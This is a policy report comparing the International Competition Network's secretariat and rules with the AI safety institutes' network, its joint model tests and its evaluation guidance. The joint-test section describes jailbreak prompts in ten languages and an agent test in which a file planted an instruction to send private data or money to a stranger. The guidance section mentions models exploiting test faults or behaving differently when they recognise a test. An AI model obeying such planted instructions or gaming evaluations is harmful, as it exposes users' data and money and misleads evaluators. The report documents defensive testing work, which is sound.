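It is even harder to judge how much agencies have used the dialogues in the years to 2026, because the conversations are normally private and any report on general trends may identify an agency only with its consent. Some authorities may have improved their procedures after a private call from a foreign agency, but outsiders probably couldn't tell whether this had happened or whether no authority had ever asked for a dialogue.

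## 2020 to 2026: how members share the secretariat's work

In 2020 Andreas Mundt announced another review of the network, to prepare for its third decade. The ICN (2021) divided the project into a search for gaps in the subjects the network covered, a check on its tools and communications, and a revision of its rules. Members and non-governmental advisers answered surveys, and officials discussed the network's future on calls and at events.

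The International Competition Network published the findings in 2022. The document does not give the total number of replies, but the percentages in its charts are consistent with replies from 72 or 73 agencies and 93 advisers. The network had 142 members at the time, so about half of them replied.

### Why agencies do not take a larger part

About two-thirds of the agencies (68%) said that something kept them from doing more in the working groups. Of the 52 agencies that described the obstacle, 38 (73%) named a lack of resources, 29% named inconvenient time zones, and 21% named language. Only two said the work had little practical relevance. The survey probably understates the shortage of resources, because agencies without enough staff to join a conference call may also lack the time to fill in a long questionnaire.

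The replies also give a rough idea of how much staff time the network uses. Agencies typically had two to four international officials who spent significant time on it, and three or four other colleagues who worked on particular projects. That makes roughly 150 to 300 international officials across the 73 or so agencies that replied. If each spent a quarter of the working week on the ICN, which is a guess, together they would do the work of roughly 35 to 75 full-time employees. Most of this time presumably goes into guidance and events, which a small central office could not have taken over.

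Of the responding agencies, 72% often followed seminars, but only 43% often contributed to work products, and 40% seldom or never did. Some blamed the way projects ran: a small team drafted the text, and everyone else saw it only near the end, often with a short deadline for comments. Twenty years earlier, agencies that missed the weekly calls on merger notification would have had much the same problem.

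Nearly all respondents thought the network's "virtual structure" was flexible and robust enough, and few wanted to change it. It had kept working when the pandemic stopped travel, because the ICN already worked mainly by telephone and e-mail. Respondents did suggest strengthening the Secretariat and assigning people to jobs such as updating the website. They also wanted more regular requests for money and better records of who had led each group, who had hosted events and how members had interpreted the rules.

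The published suggestions do not include a stand-alone secretariat. This is some evidence that members were content without one, but satisfied members were probably more likely to reply, and the FTC and the German authority, which led the project, had done much to build the existing system.

### From Canada to Italy

Canada's Competition Bureau, the ICN's de facto secretariat in the early years, was still serving as its secretariat in 2019, when the ICN set up its framework on agency procedures. The bureau's press release about the framework, *International community creates new framework for fair and effective competition law enforcement*, lists serving as the ICN's Secretariat among the bureau's leadership roles.

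Minutes of a Steering Group call in February 2018 show some of the Secretariat's work. It circulated a chart of speakers for the small-group sessions at the next conference and presented a financial statement (ICN 2018). The minutes give no amounts, but they refer to an "ICN SPA", which may stand for specified purpose account, a Canadian government term for money that a department holds for a particular use. If so, the network kept its money on a member's books and did not need its own bank account.

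Other members were already doing jobs that a central office might have done. A vice chair was overseeing the new website, and a membership group had sent welcome letters to authorities from Bangladesh and the United Arab Emirates. An official called the Horizontal Coordinator had reviewed all the working groups' plans for the coming year.

The Secretariat moved to the Italian competition authority (AGCM) during the working year that ended in May 2025. ICN's *Statement of Achievements 2024/2025* (2025) describes AGCM as the "anchor agency for a multi-agency team". It gives no reason for the move and does not name the previous host, which was presumably still Canada. The new arrangement fits the survey's call for defined support roles, and it divides work that one agency had done for many years. Canada stayed on the team, so its officials could explain old files and decisions to the Italians.

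An ICN list of posts from spring 2026 names six supporting agencies and shows how much of the network's administration is handled outside the Secretariat.

| Job | Who did it in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Secretariat | Italy as anchor agency, with Australia, Canada, Singapore, South Africa, the UK and the US FTC |
| Membership | South Korea and Spain |
| The network's rules | Canada and India |
| Promotion and implementation of ICN guidance | Mexico, with two posts vacant |
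| Leadership of the five working groups | 20 agencies, four for each group |

The list does not show how the seven Secretariat agencies divide the work. Neither the network's rules nor its annual statements give the secretariat's staff numbers or cost. Without the estimate of running costs that Hollman and Kovacic recommended in 2011, outsiders cannot tell whether the hosted secretariat is cheaper than a small permanent office or just spreads the cost across the seven agencies' budgets.

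In 2025–26 AGCM also co-chaired the agency effectiveness group, helped to lead a project on cooperation between authorities, and organised an advocacy contest with the World Bank. One of its officials was the contact for a planned "Competition Learning Hub" with UNCTAD, according to the ICN (2025). The six supporting agencies make the Secretariat less dependent on its host, but if the Italian government cut AGCM's international budget, several projects would suffer at once.

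### The rules of May 2025

Canada and India led the revision of the Operational Framework, the network's rules. The Steering Group expected a first draft in September 2021, and members adopted the final text more than three and a half years later.

Under the ICN rules, the Steering Group chooses the Secretariat at the annual conference in even-numbered years, for a two-year term that it can renew. It chooses the chair in odd-numbered years, so the two posts should not normally change in the same year. The Secretariat works under the direction of the chair and the Steering Group. It handles elections and funds, helps prepare meetings, runs the website, keeps the records, helps coordinate events and projects, and supports efforts to involve new members.

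The rules encourage agencies to rotate these roles but do not limit the number of renewals. A strict limit would spread the work among more agencies, but it would also force a capable host to hand over the files just when its staff knew them well. The Steering Group first had to choose or renew the Secretariat under these rules at the 2026 conference in Manila. The conference agenda listed Michele Pacillo of AGCM as the Secretariat's representative, and by September the network had not announced a new host on its news page.

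The anchor agency must belong to the Steering Group, whose terms last only one year, so in theory it could lose its seat halfway through its term as host. The rules contain no specific procedure for replacing an anchor agency that withdraws early, but if the chair leaves early, the Secretariat must invite candidates within a month of the announcement.

The Steering Group decides most matters by consensus, which the rules now define as "almost all" of its members supporting a proposal or abstaining. Members must discuss objections properly without unduly delaying decisions, and those who still disagree may express their dissent. A single agency can therefore no longer count on blocking a decision, but the rules do not specify how many objections are enough to block one. In a group of 22, a chair would probably go ahead despite one objection and hesitate at four.

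Electing a chair takes much less support. When several candidates stand, the winner needs more than half of the votes, and half of the Steering Group is enough for a quorum. The group has 22 members, so 11 make a quorum and six votes could in principle elect the chair of a network of more than 140 agencies. The rules limit the chair to two two-year terms, which would prevent another tenure as long as Mundt's twelve years.

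The outgoing Steering Group still recommends its own successors, and the full membership confirms them by consensus at the conference. The group must favour agencies that have contributed a lot and have not served recently. It also aims to include "up to three" members that did not serve in the previous term, though this wording sets no minimum.

Turnover on the ICN Steering Group has been low so far, though the old rules applied for most of that time. Of the 22 agencies on the group's list in May 2026, 18 had also taken part in the February 2018 call. The other four were those of Egypt, Hungary, Kenya and the Philippines. Three participants in the 2018 call, from Colombia, the Netherlands and Russia, were no longer on the list. In a network without permanent staff, this stability helps agencies remember what they decided and why, but it leaves few places for the other 120 or so members.

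Each member provides resources in whatever ways its national rules allow. Some of the money pays for eligible agencies to travel to events. A conference host pays for the venue, some meals and the local planning. It may accept private sponsorship if the Steering Group approves and the arrangement does not suggest a conflict of interest, which is a danger for agencies that investigate companies.

Hosting can require help from other parts of the host's government. Before the Manila conference, the Philippine president's office ordered government agencies to work with the competition commission on the preparations, BusinessWorld reported. The order also described support from local governments and the private sector as necessary.

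Hosting smaller events spreads the cost among members. During 2024–25, members hosted workshops in Mexico City, Taipei, Rio de Janeiro and Budapest. More than 200 cartel specialists from 42 agencies attended the Mexico City workshop. A permanent secretariat with a modest budget could hardly have paid for all these events and would probably have relied on hosts too.

### Keeping old guidance current

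By 2022 the ICN's catalogue contained more than 150 work products. Many survey respondents valued the collections in which agencies describe their own laws and practices, but warned that these were useful only if somebody kept updating them. The review advised working groups to consider, before starting or continuing such a collection, whether they had the capacity to update it.

The cartel manual's chapter on raids shows that members can take a long time to start a revision but carry it out well. They had last updated the chapter in 2009, the year WhatsApp was launched. By 2025 firms in cartels were increasingly using private e-mail accounts and messaging apps, and a webinar on finding evidence in them drew 268 people over two sessions. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) led the revision with the authorities of Brazil, Canada, Mexico and Spain and South Korea's justice ministry.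 They consulted the cartel group twice and asked outside advisers for comments. The Steering Group approved the new chapter in March 2025.

That year, the European Commission also led an update of two chapters of the merger guidance on how a merger between competitors can do harm. One covers unilateral effects, where the merged firm can raise prices because customers have lost a good alternative. The other covers coordinated effects, where the merger makes it easier for the remaining firms to stop competing hard. Both chapters now take more account of innovation and fast-changing markets. Members also updated the general recommendations on merger analysis.

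The advocacy group, meanwhile, repeated a 2005 survey on how authorities explain competition policy to judges, twenty years after it was first done.

The CMA and the Commission are among the network's largest members, and each could assign people to a revision. If no such agency takes on a document, it can go unrevised for a long time, because nobody has a standing duty to notice that it is out of date. The Secretariat's main functions under the 2025 rules include keeping documents but not checking whether they need revision. Members must formally review the rules every ten years, but the rules set no similar deadline for the recommended practices or manuals.

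The Third Decade report recommended a general review of old work, to be done in time to plan the 2023–24 year, but the review has gone slowly. In ICN's *Statement of achievements 2023/2024* (2024), the agency effectiveness group listed reviewing and updating its products as a current or upcoming topic. The item was missing from the group's list a year later and returned in its plans in September 2025. Andrea Marván, who became chair in May 2025, also asked the groups to start a comprehensive review or give it priority. In her programme for 2025 to 2027, *Chair Andrea Marvan's Vision for the ICN*, she treats the review as work still to do.

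The training videos need less upkeep than tables of national laws and have reached a large audience. By 2022 the ICN had more than 30 modules, two of which had over 10,000 views each. Of the agencies that answered the survey, 84% used the videos and 58% had built them into their own staff training.

### Getting members to use the guidance

The 2022 survey covered a much wider range of guidance than the earlier studies of merger procedure. Nearly four in five responding agencies said ICN work had inspired some change. Most of the changes were inside the agency, with 55% reporting changes to their internal practices and the same share to their training. Thirty-two per cent reported changes to procedural rules or legislation and 22% to substantive ones, such as the legal test for a merger. This is consistent with the earlier finding that agencies can change their own procedures more easily than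 the law. But the figures are self-reported, and the half of the membership that did not reply probably used the guidance less.

About four in five members supported outreach to agencies, but only about a third wanted working groups to report on how members used ICN guidance. Agencies that have ignored a recommendation have little reason to want such reports. Marván's programme includes an informal way of tracking reforms to national competition systems, which would at least show where the ICN might offer help.

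A separate team promotes the guidance and helps agencies put it into practice. In 2024–25 the Portuguese authority, the FTC and the Mexican authority did this work. By spring 2026 only the Mexican authority remained, and the other two posts were vacant. The posts rotate annually, so the ICN may have been about to fill them. Even a temporary gap matters in a team of three, especially as the Third Decade report had given the team several new tasks, including a programme to help members with reforms.

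The unilateral conduct group planned a webinar for 27 March 2025 to promote its existing work, particularly revised chapters of its workbook on dominant firms. It postponed the webinar indefinitely but said it might return to the idea if enough members were interested. The postponement may have been reasonable given limited time, since the group had held two other webinars that winter and a workshop in Rio de Janeiro in March. It also suggests that, when time is short, members prefer discussing new problems to promoting finished guidance.

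The ICN still has the subject on its agenda. The Manila organisers titled the last day of the conference "Implementation", and Canadian, South African and Egyptian officials discussed it with William Kovacic in a half-hour plenary.

The website has been less successful. In 2021 the Secretariat presented a new calendar of working group events, and the Third Decade report recommended planning for a major review and possible overhaul of the site before 2026. In August 2026 the meetings page on the ICN website was still headed "Calendar Test". The three newest items there covered almost ten months, and none was about the Manila conference. Members had called the website the network's main source of information, and agencies that are not on the regular calls depend on it most. Even one part-time employee, paid by a member or the network and clearly responsible for maintaining the site, could have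 made a noticeable difference.

### A new chair and a changed Mexican authority

Mundt, the long-serving chair, handed over to Marván at the Edinburgh conference in May 2025 and remained on the Steering Group. The Secretariat moved to a new administrative host in Italy in the same working year, but the network kept to its annual timetable. The Steering Group approved the next set of work plans on 16 September 2025, and the leaders presented them to members the next day.

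Mexico then replaced the competition authority that Marván headed. The ICN chooses an individual as chair from the agency representatives on its Steering Group, so she could have lost the position if the new body had appointed someone else. She remained chair, and the ICN (2026) agenda for the Manila conference listed her under the new National Antitrust Commission. Edgar Jaimes, who worked with her and led a session there for young and small agencies, had also moved from the old authority to the new one.

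Separating the chair from the Secretariat also reduced the risk, because Italy's agency handled the records, website and elections. Under the founding Memorandum, the chair's agency would have done this work, and the reorganisation in Mexico could have disrupted it as well as the leadership.

### American participation since 2025

The United States has stayed in the network but holds fewer leadership roles. In 2024–25 the Justice Department co-chaired the cartel group, and the FTC had posts in merger work, implementation and several special projects. By spring 2026 neither agency co-chaired a working group. Co-chairs serve limited terms, so the change in the cartel group may have been ordinary rotation. The network has not explained why the FTC left the implementation team. Some of the special projects had ended or were no longer on the list of posts.

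The FTC still supports the Secretariat and helps lead the cooperation project. The Justice Department has joined the leadership of the framework on agency procedures, which grew out of the department's proposal.

The heads of both US agencies spoke in Edinburgh in 2025. A year later in Manila, four officials from the two agencies spoke or chaired sessions, but neither agency's head was on the agenda. Distance may have been a reason, though the heads of the French and Spanish authorities, who also had far to travel, were both due to speak. One year's agenda is too little to show that the United States is withdrawing, and both agencies were still on the Steering Group list in May 2026.

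Another American initiative continued under a different host. In 2023 the FTC, then under Lina Khan, set up a group for the technologists and data scientists who work at competition authorities, and the group held its first forum in Washington in March 2024. The CMA then took over as chair and hosted a second forum in Edinburgh in May 2025. Agencies can keep a popular project going this way if another member has the money and staff to take it on, as the CMA did, but an authority with thirty employees probably could not take over a project like this one.

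### The 2026 conference and work plans

The Philippine Competition Commission hosted the network's 25th annual conference from 5 to 8 May 2026. The event usually attracts about 400 regulators and experts, according to *Today marked the opening of the 25th Annual Conference* (2026), a notice from Uzbekistan's competition authority. All five working groups held sessions in Manila. Agency heads also met privately to discuss industrial policy and the effects of rising energy prices, both of which can lead governments to pressure their own competition authorities.

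Smaller and newer authorities were more visible than they had been in the network's early years. Officials from Namibia, Eswatini, Paraguay and French Polynesia spoke, and the South African and Kenyan authorities were leading a project on food and agriculture, which had already surveyed 45 members and produced a report in 2025. The subject matters particularly in poorer countries, where families spend a larger part of their income on food.

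On 9 September 2026 the Steering Group approved the work plans for 2026–27 and scheduled the call to present them for 17 September. The ICN (2026) published seven plans, covering the same areas as the year before, namely the five working groups, the food project and the framework on agency procedures. The merger group had asked for a member to host its 2027 workshop, with offers due by 8 September.

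## 2024 to 2026: the AI institutes' network begins without a secretariat

The UK and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The institutes mainly employ technical experts, and most were still small a year later. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, puts the typical budget at around $10 million a year and the staff of the more established institutes at 20 to 30. The UK institute had a much larger budget of about £50 million a year.

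### From Seoul to San Francisco

Governments agreed to link the institutes at the next summit, in Seoul, where they released a statement of intent on 21 May 2024. According to CSIS, the statement set no specific goals or ways of working, and suggested only that cooperation "may include" activities such as coordinating research and developing tests together.

The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but took part only through the EU. Kenya joined after the statement. Some members had no institute yet, and Kenya and Australia had not said whether they would create one, so the founding documents also refer to "government mandated offices".

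The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities in its mission statement. Members planned to advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, work towards common testing practices, develop shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and involve countries at every level of development. The statement qualifies each priority with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

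The US institute became the network's first chair. According to a fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Commerce, members would discuss further details of governance, structure and the timing of meetings in San Francisco. The fact sheet also announced more than $11 million from three governments and several private funders for research on the risks of AI-generated content. None of the listed funding was for running the network.

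### Who did the administration

The AI institutes set up their network without a secretariat. The reason is unclear, because they do not appear to have published any decision about one. The ICN's founders, by contrast, explained in their Memorandum why they did not plan one. The AI institutes had only six months between Seoul and San Francisco, and several were still hiring their first staff, so they may not have had time to consider the question.

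*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reported that the UK and US institutes were organising the network's meetings and passing information between members. The US State and Commerce departments helped with the San Francisco meeting. National governments paid for all of this directly. The paper describes the network at that time as more a gathering of separate bodies than a body in its own right.

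Members divided the technical work by subject. The EU's AI Office and the UK coordinated a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, according to the European Commission. Singapore co-led the testing work, as GovInsider reports in *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. Australia and Canada led the writing of a research agenda on AI-generated content, which the network published in July 2025.

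### Proposals for a secretariat

Several think tanks offered advice before the San Francisco meeting. Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed a small secretariat staffed by the member institutes. The UK and the United States would probably hold the permanent posts, because their institutes were the most developed, and one to three other members would take turns in the remaining posts. The secretariat would relieve the institutes that were informally keeping meetings and joint projects going, help projects continue, and give other international bodies a clear point of contact.

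They wanted the secretariat to stay modest at first so it would not become a separate centre of power. More of the posts could rotate as other institutes matured. Members would pay for the secretariat jointly, through voluntary contributions at first and perhaps later through a formula based on the size of each economy. The same fund could help poorer members join working groups.

This would have been a hosted secretariat with shared funding. It depended heavily on the UK and the United States staying equally committed. That was already in doubt by the following summer, when the United States did not take part in the network's third joint test.

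The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, compared three models in *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website.

| Model | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Members take turns, as in the G7 | Shares the work and the influence; each host brings its own expertise | Priorities shift and knowledge is lost at each handover |
| One country hosts permanently | Stable; uses existing staff and contacts | Other members may suspect the host of favouring its own priorities |
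| The UN or OECD hosts | Credibility, legal protection, fairer funding and links to countries without institutes | Slow procedures, less attention to the most advanced AI and more difficulty working with companies |

The article did not choose between them, but it listed many duties for the secretariat, including aligning research agendas, standardising evaluations, handling the admission of members, raising money and representing the network abroad. An office with all these duties would have needed far more staff than the modest one Adan, Guest and Araujo had in mind, and it would have taken part in the network's substantive work as well as its administration.

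CSIS was more concerned with who should lead. By default, members had equal standing and decided by consensus or by opting in to projects. CSIS warned that consensus can make action difficult and that a rotating leader may achieve little or favour its own country's interests. It recommended giving more say to members that contributed more money, time and expertise, which would also encourage the others to invest. This arrangement would probably have put the UK and the United States in charge.

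CSIS openly wanted the United States to lead, partly because the network's safety practices would mostly affect American companies. Microsoft, one of those companies, funded the paper. The argument about incentives is still reasonable, but a country with two or three specialists could never earn much influence under such a rule, however useful those specialists were.

CSIS also suggested meeting about every six months, and members have come close to that. After San Francisco, they met in Vancouver in July 2025, San Diego in December 2025 and Seoul in July 2026. All three meetings took place alongside a large AI research conference, so many outside experts were already in town. Even so, travel may be a problem for some members. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) lists nine members as present in Vancouver, with only Kenya missing.

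### Three joint tests

The network's first substantial work was a series of tests that several institutes ran on the same AI models. The tests were meant to improve testing methods, so the results are poor evidence about which models are safe.

| Published | Lead institutes | Models tested | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Fourteen for the multilingual questions |
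| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Resisting harmful requests; cybersecurity (Mistral Large only) | Ten for harmful requests |
| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Four unnamed models, two in each part | Leaks of private information and fraud; cybersecurity | Nine for leaks and fraud |

The first test showed that institutes can easily get different results for the same model. *A Pilot Testing Exercise* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) reports that the three lead institutes gave Llama 3.1 the same set of school mathematics problems. The US institute found that the model answered 96.4% correctly, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%. The teams compared their code and records and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the answer from the model's response and in how long a response they allowed. After the corrections, Singapore's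 figure rose to 96.2%.

The institutes deliberately wrote different instructions for the reading comprehension test. The model's scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 out of 100. The US team, which had spent extra time refining its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, recorded the highest score. Neither the lowest nor the highest score was wrong, but a minister who saw only one of them could have formed quite a different view of the model.

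For the second test, the institutes translated almost 700 English prompts into nine other languages. Some were requests for help with crimes or with violating someone's privacy, and others were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safety rules. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, and Australia and Japan repeated the test in Mandarin and Japanese. Another AI model graded the answers, and then people at the institutes who knew each language checked the grades.

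*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that the models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though generally within 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against attempts to trick the models. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model might warn the user about a harmful request but then partly help with it. These findings are only indicative, because each language was tested in a single run and most had few human reviewers.

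The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the human reviewers often disagreed with the AI grader, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. This is a good argument for international testing, since few institutes could find qualified reviewers for ten languages among their own staff. In a separate part of the test, the UK ran Mistral Large on cybersecurity tasks, including a set that France supplied.

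The third test examined agents, which are AI models that plan a series of steps and use software tools to carry them out. In some tasks, a user made a harmless request that required the agent to read a file containing an instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent failed if it obeyed the instruction or refused the harmless request. The tools were simulated, so no real data or money could be sent.

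*International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the agents passed only about 40% of the English tasks, and that the best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In the earlier test, which used ordinary conversations, the highest rates had reached about 99%. The two tests used different models and questions, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still do harm when it has tools. The AI graders disagreed with the human reviewers on about a quarter of the tasks, and for most languages they were too lenient.

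The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) notes that the AI Office, the UK and Australia were the three members that ran the cybersecurity tasks. The methods again affected the results. The agents had run into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. A stronger model could probably have worked around these faults, but the scores may still have understated what the tested models could do.

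Running a test gives an institute more control than translating prompts or checking answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's documented role in the three tests. Adan had also co-written the 2024 proposal for a secretariat. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya first checked answers and later wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them. Its staff co-authored the final report, but there is no record of Kenya running a model.

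Taking part has therefore not clearly given Kenya the equipment or experience to repeat the tests alone, though it may still be able to. A secretariat that only arranged meetings would not change this, but the joint fund that Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed might have helped.

The network published three tests within nine months. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues had found no more by November 2026, sixteen months after the third. By then members had turned to writing guidance.

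### A new name and a coordinator

In December 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, hosted a meeting of the directors in San Diego. Members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became Network Coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) had reported both changes a day before the official announcement, based on a draft document.

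In a press release of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the network's new name to its changing priorities and the pace of AI development. By then, the UK had replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name, and the American institute had dropped "safety" from its name. The network's new name may therefore partly reflect how its two leading members wanted to describe their work. The network's work changed less than its name, since the joint tests had always been mainly about methods.

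The press release gives little detail about the coordinator's role beyond helping to shape efforts to measure AI rigorously. It does not mention the post of chair, which the United States had held, so it is unclear whether the coordinator replaced the chair or both posts exist.

The United States remained active in the network after the change. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a statement from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says that CAISI intends to promote technical practices that encourage innovation and "reflect American values", and that it will continue to advocate for American interests. Other members presumably have national aims too, even if they state them less bluntly. The ICN's founders wanted officials to speak as experts and not as representatives of their governments, which seems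 harder to expect in the AI institutes' network.

### What members agreed in February 2026

The network published its first list of agreed points on 13 February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight:

- evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start;
- they should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
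- they should fit the test conditions to the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its normal performance;
- they should check the quality of their results even when resources are short;
- they should describe each evaluation separately in a report;
- they should make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- they should state how uncertain the results are and make the tests realistic;
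- they should consider different languages and cultures.

Few competent evaluators would object to any of these points, but ten governments can still use the list as a starting point. Some of the points clearly draw on experience, since members had seen in their own tests how much undocumented settings could change a score and how an AI grader could make mistakes in Telugu.

Members and companies discussed, but did not agree on, whether every evaluation needs a risk model, a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm. Some outside evaluators use one, while others only measure how well a model does on public tests. There was also no agreement on how flexible report templates should be. Three other questions remained open: what to put first when money and time are short, how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities, and how to test a complete product instead of only the model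 inside it.

### The first guidance

The UK institute promised in February to lead work that year on turning these points into more detailed guidance. The network completed the document in July 2026, in time for its Seoul meeting. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test AI models for governments and businesses. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers.

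UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) divides the advice into four parts. The first is about choosing the right test. Evaluators should define exactly what they want to measure and check that an existing test measures it. For example, a bank that wants to know whether a model can answer customers' questions about mortgages would learn very little from the model's high score on a university physics exam. Evaluators should also avoid tests so easy that all the leading models get nearly full marks, and tests whose questions a model may have seen during training.

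The second part covers comparisons between models. Evaluators should score every model's answers in the same way, but they do not always have to give every model the same instructions. Wording that suits one model may confuse another and make it look less capable than it is. Evaluators may therefore need to adapt the instructions to each model when they want to find out what it can do at its best, but they should keep the wording the same when they want to see how models respond to a particular instruction. The 2024 reading test had shown how much this choice could matter.

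Capability elicitation, the subject of the third part, means adjusting instructions and settings until a model shows what it can do. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the instructions on the same questions will eventually find wording that happens to suit those questions, and the final score will be too high. The guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets.

With a test of 400 questions, for example, an evaluator might use four to see how the model responds and 296 to refine the instructions. The evaluator would hold back the remaining 100 until the end and report only the score on those. The network offers these proportions as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large test could use a smaller share for refining.

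The last part explains how to run the test and find mistakes. Evaluators should start with a small trial and keep complete records, including the model's version and the company that supplied it. They should also read some of the model's answers in full, since an average score can hide problems. The model may have found the answers online, exploited a fault in the test, or behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. The supplier may also be running a degraded version of the model without the evaluator knowing.

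This practical advice could help a new evaluator avoid expensive mistakes. But the guidance covers only the use of existing tests. It doesn't explain how to build new ones or how to interpret the results, which is what an official deciding whether to use a model most needs to know. It also omits agents, which the network had tested a year earlier, and refers readers to other organisations' work on them.

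The guidance also relies heavily on one member. It builds on NIST's document AI 800-2 and refers readers to it for more detail in nearly every section. This probably helped the network finish in five months. But the guidance links to NIST's initial public draft, so when NIST changes its text, someone will have to check whether the network's guidance still matches it.

It is too early to know whether evaluators are following the guidance, but members have begun to publicise it. On 24 July, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), a short summary with a link to the British website.

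### The companion papers

Individual institutes took on most of the questions that members had left open in February. The Singapore institute wrote about testing complete AI products, the Canadian institute about what evaluators should disclose, and France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) about priorities when resources are limited. The safety unit of the EU's AI Office also contributed a post to the series, according to the Canadian paper, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which is on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED). Each paper gives its own institute's view, so members could publish without first agreeing on every sentence.

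The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) grew out of the directors' discussion in San Diego. It recommends realistic test environments and a mix of human and automated grading, because users interact with a whole application, not just the model. INESIA advises evaluators to first ask what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. They can then run a quick, small test to see whether a more thorough one is worthwhile.

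The Canadian paper recommends that evaluators be as open as possible, but not publish methods for getting round a model's safeguards or test questions about making weapons. It also recommends keeping some ordinary test questions private, because developers might otherwise train their models on them.

The paper also explains why a score needs a margin of error. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its true success rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. Canada's institute wanted report templates to be flexible, but the network as a whole had not settled the question.

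### What is known about the coordinator

The UK institute has done more as coordinator than its government's announcement suggested. It published the account of what members agreed in San Diego, committed to leading the writing of the guidance and announced the result in July. This makes it a form of hosted secretariat, though it does more of the drafting than the ICN's anchor agency is supposed to do. The UK was a natural choice because it had one of the largest budgets in 2024 and was already doing some of this work before the launch.

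The UK government's announcement and the institute's posts of February and July 2026 do not specify how long the coordinator role lasts, what it costs or what powers come with it. In February the institute referred to its role as coordinator "in 2026", which could mean a one-year term or simply the year ahead. Members have not announced who would take over if the role ends in December. It is also unclear whether the coordinator can set the agenda or only carry out what members have agreed, and whether other members contribute to the cost.

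Members also publish the network's papers on their own websites. The Canadian government's site has the mission statement, the Singapore institute's has reports on the first two tests, and the UK institute's has the February agreement. A new evaluator would have to know which site has each paper.

After the Seoul meeting, UK AISI announced that members would work on further guidance, particularly on agents. They did not appear to have published any by early December 2026.

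## Which conditions behind the competition network's survival hold for AI institutes

The ICN adopted its first recommended practices eleven months after its launch. The AI institutes needed fifteen months to agree on a list of eight general points and twenty to finish their first detailed guidance.

| | ICN, first two years from October 2001 | AI institutes' network, first two years from November 2024 |
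|---|---|---|
| Members at launch | Agencies from 14 jurisdictions | 10 |
| Later membership | About 85 by April 2004 | 10 in July 2026 |
| First subjects | Merger control, advocacy | Testing methods, AI-generated content, risk assessment |
| Agreed guidance | Eight general principles and seven recommended practices, all on merger procedure | Eight points of consensus and one guidance document |
| Other work | A 61-page report on advocacy, model legal provisions, case studies | Three joint tests, a research agenda, papers by single institutes |

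The ICN had an easier start than the AI institutes because lawyers, agencies and the OECD had already studied merger filings for years, so its members mostly had to choose among known answers. The AI institutes spent much of their first year running tests to find out why their results differed. After the UK institute committed in February 2026 to leading the drafting, the guidance took five months, which is quick by ICN standards.

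The difference in membership is harder to dismiss. The ICN opened membership to every competition authority and grew several times over in two and a half years, while the AI institutes' network still has its original ten members.

### Mandates and budgets

A competition authority has a law to enforce. When Mexico replaced its authority, the country still had a competition law, so a successor agency took over the work and sent the same person to chair the ICN.

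Most AI institutes have no such law behind them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies without regulatory powers. Among the early members of the institutes' network, only the EU's AI Office had such powers, because it enforces the EU's AI Act, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. A government that loses interest in one of the other institutes can probably rename, redirect or close it without repealing a law.

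The think tank also collected what governments had said about money by the autumn of 2024.

| Institute | Parent body | Funding known in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Science and technology department | £100 million at first, with yearly funding held at its 2024–25 level until 2030 |
| US | NIST, part of the Commerce Department | $10 million for 2024–25, decided year by year |
| EU | European Commission | €46.5 million to set up, moved from existing budgets |
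| Canada | Industry department | C$50 million over five years |
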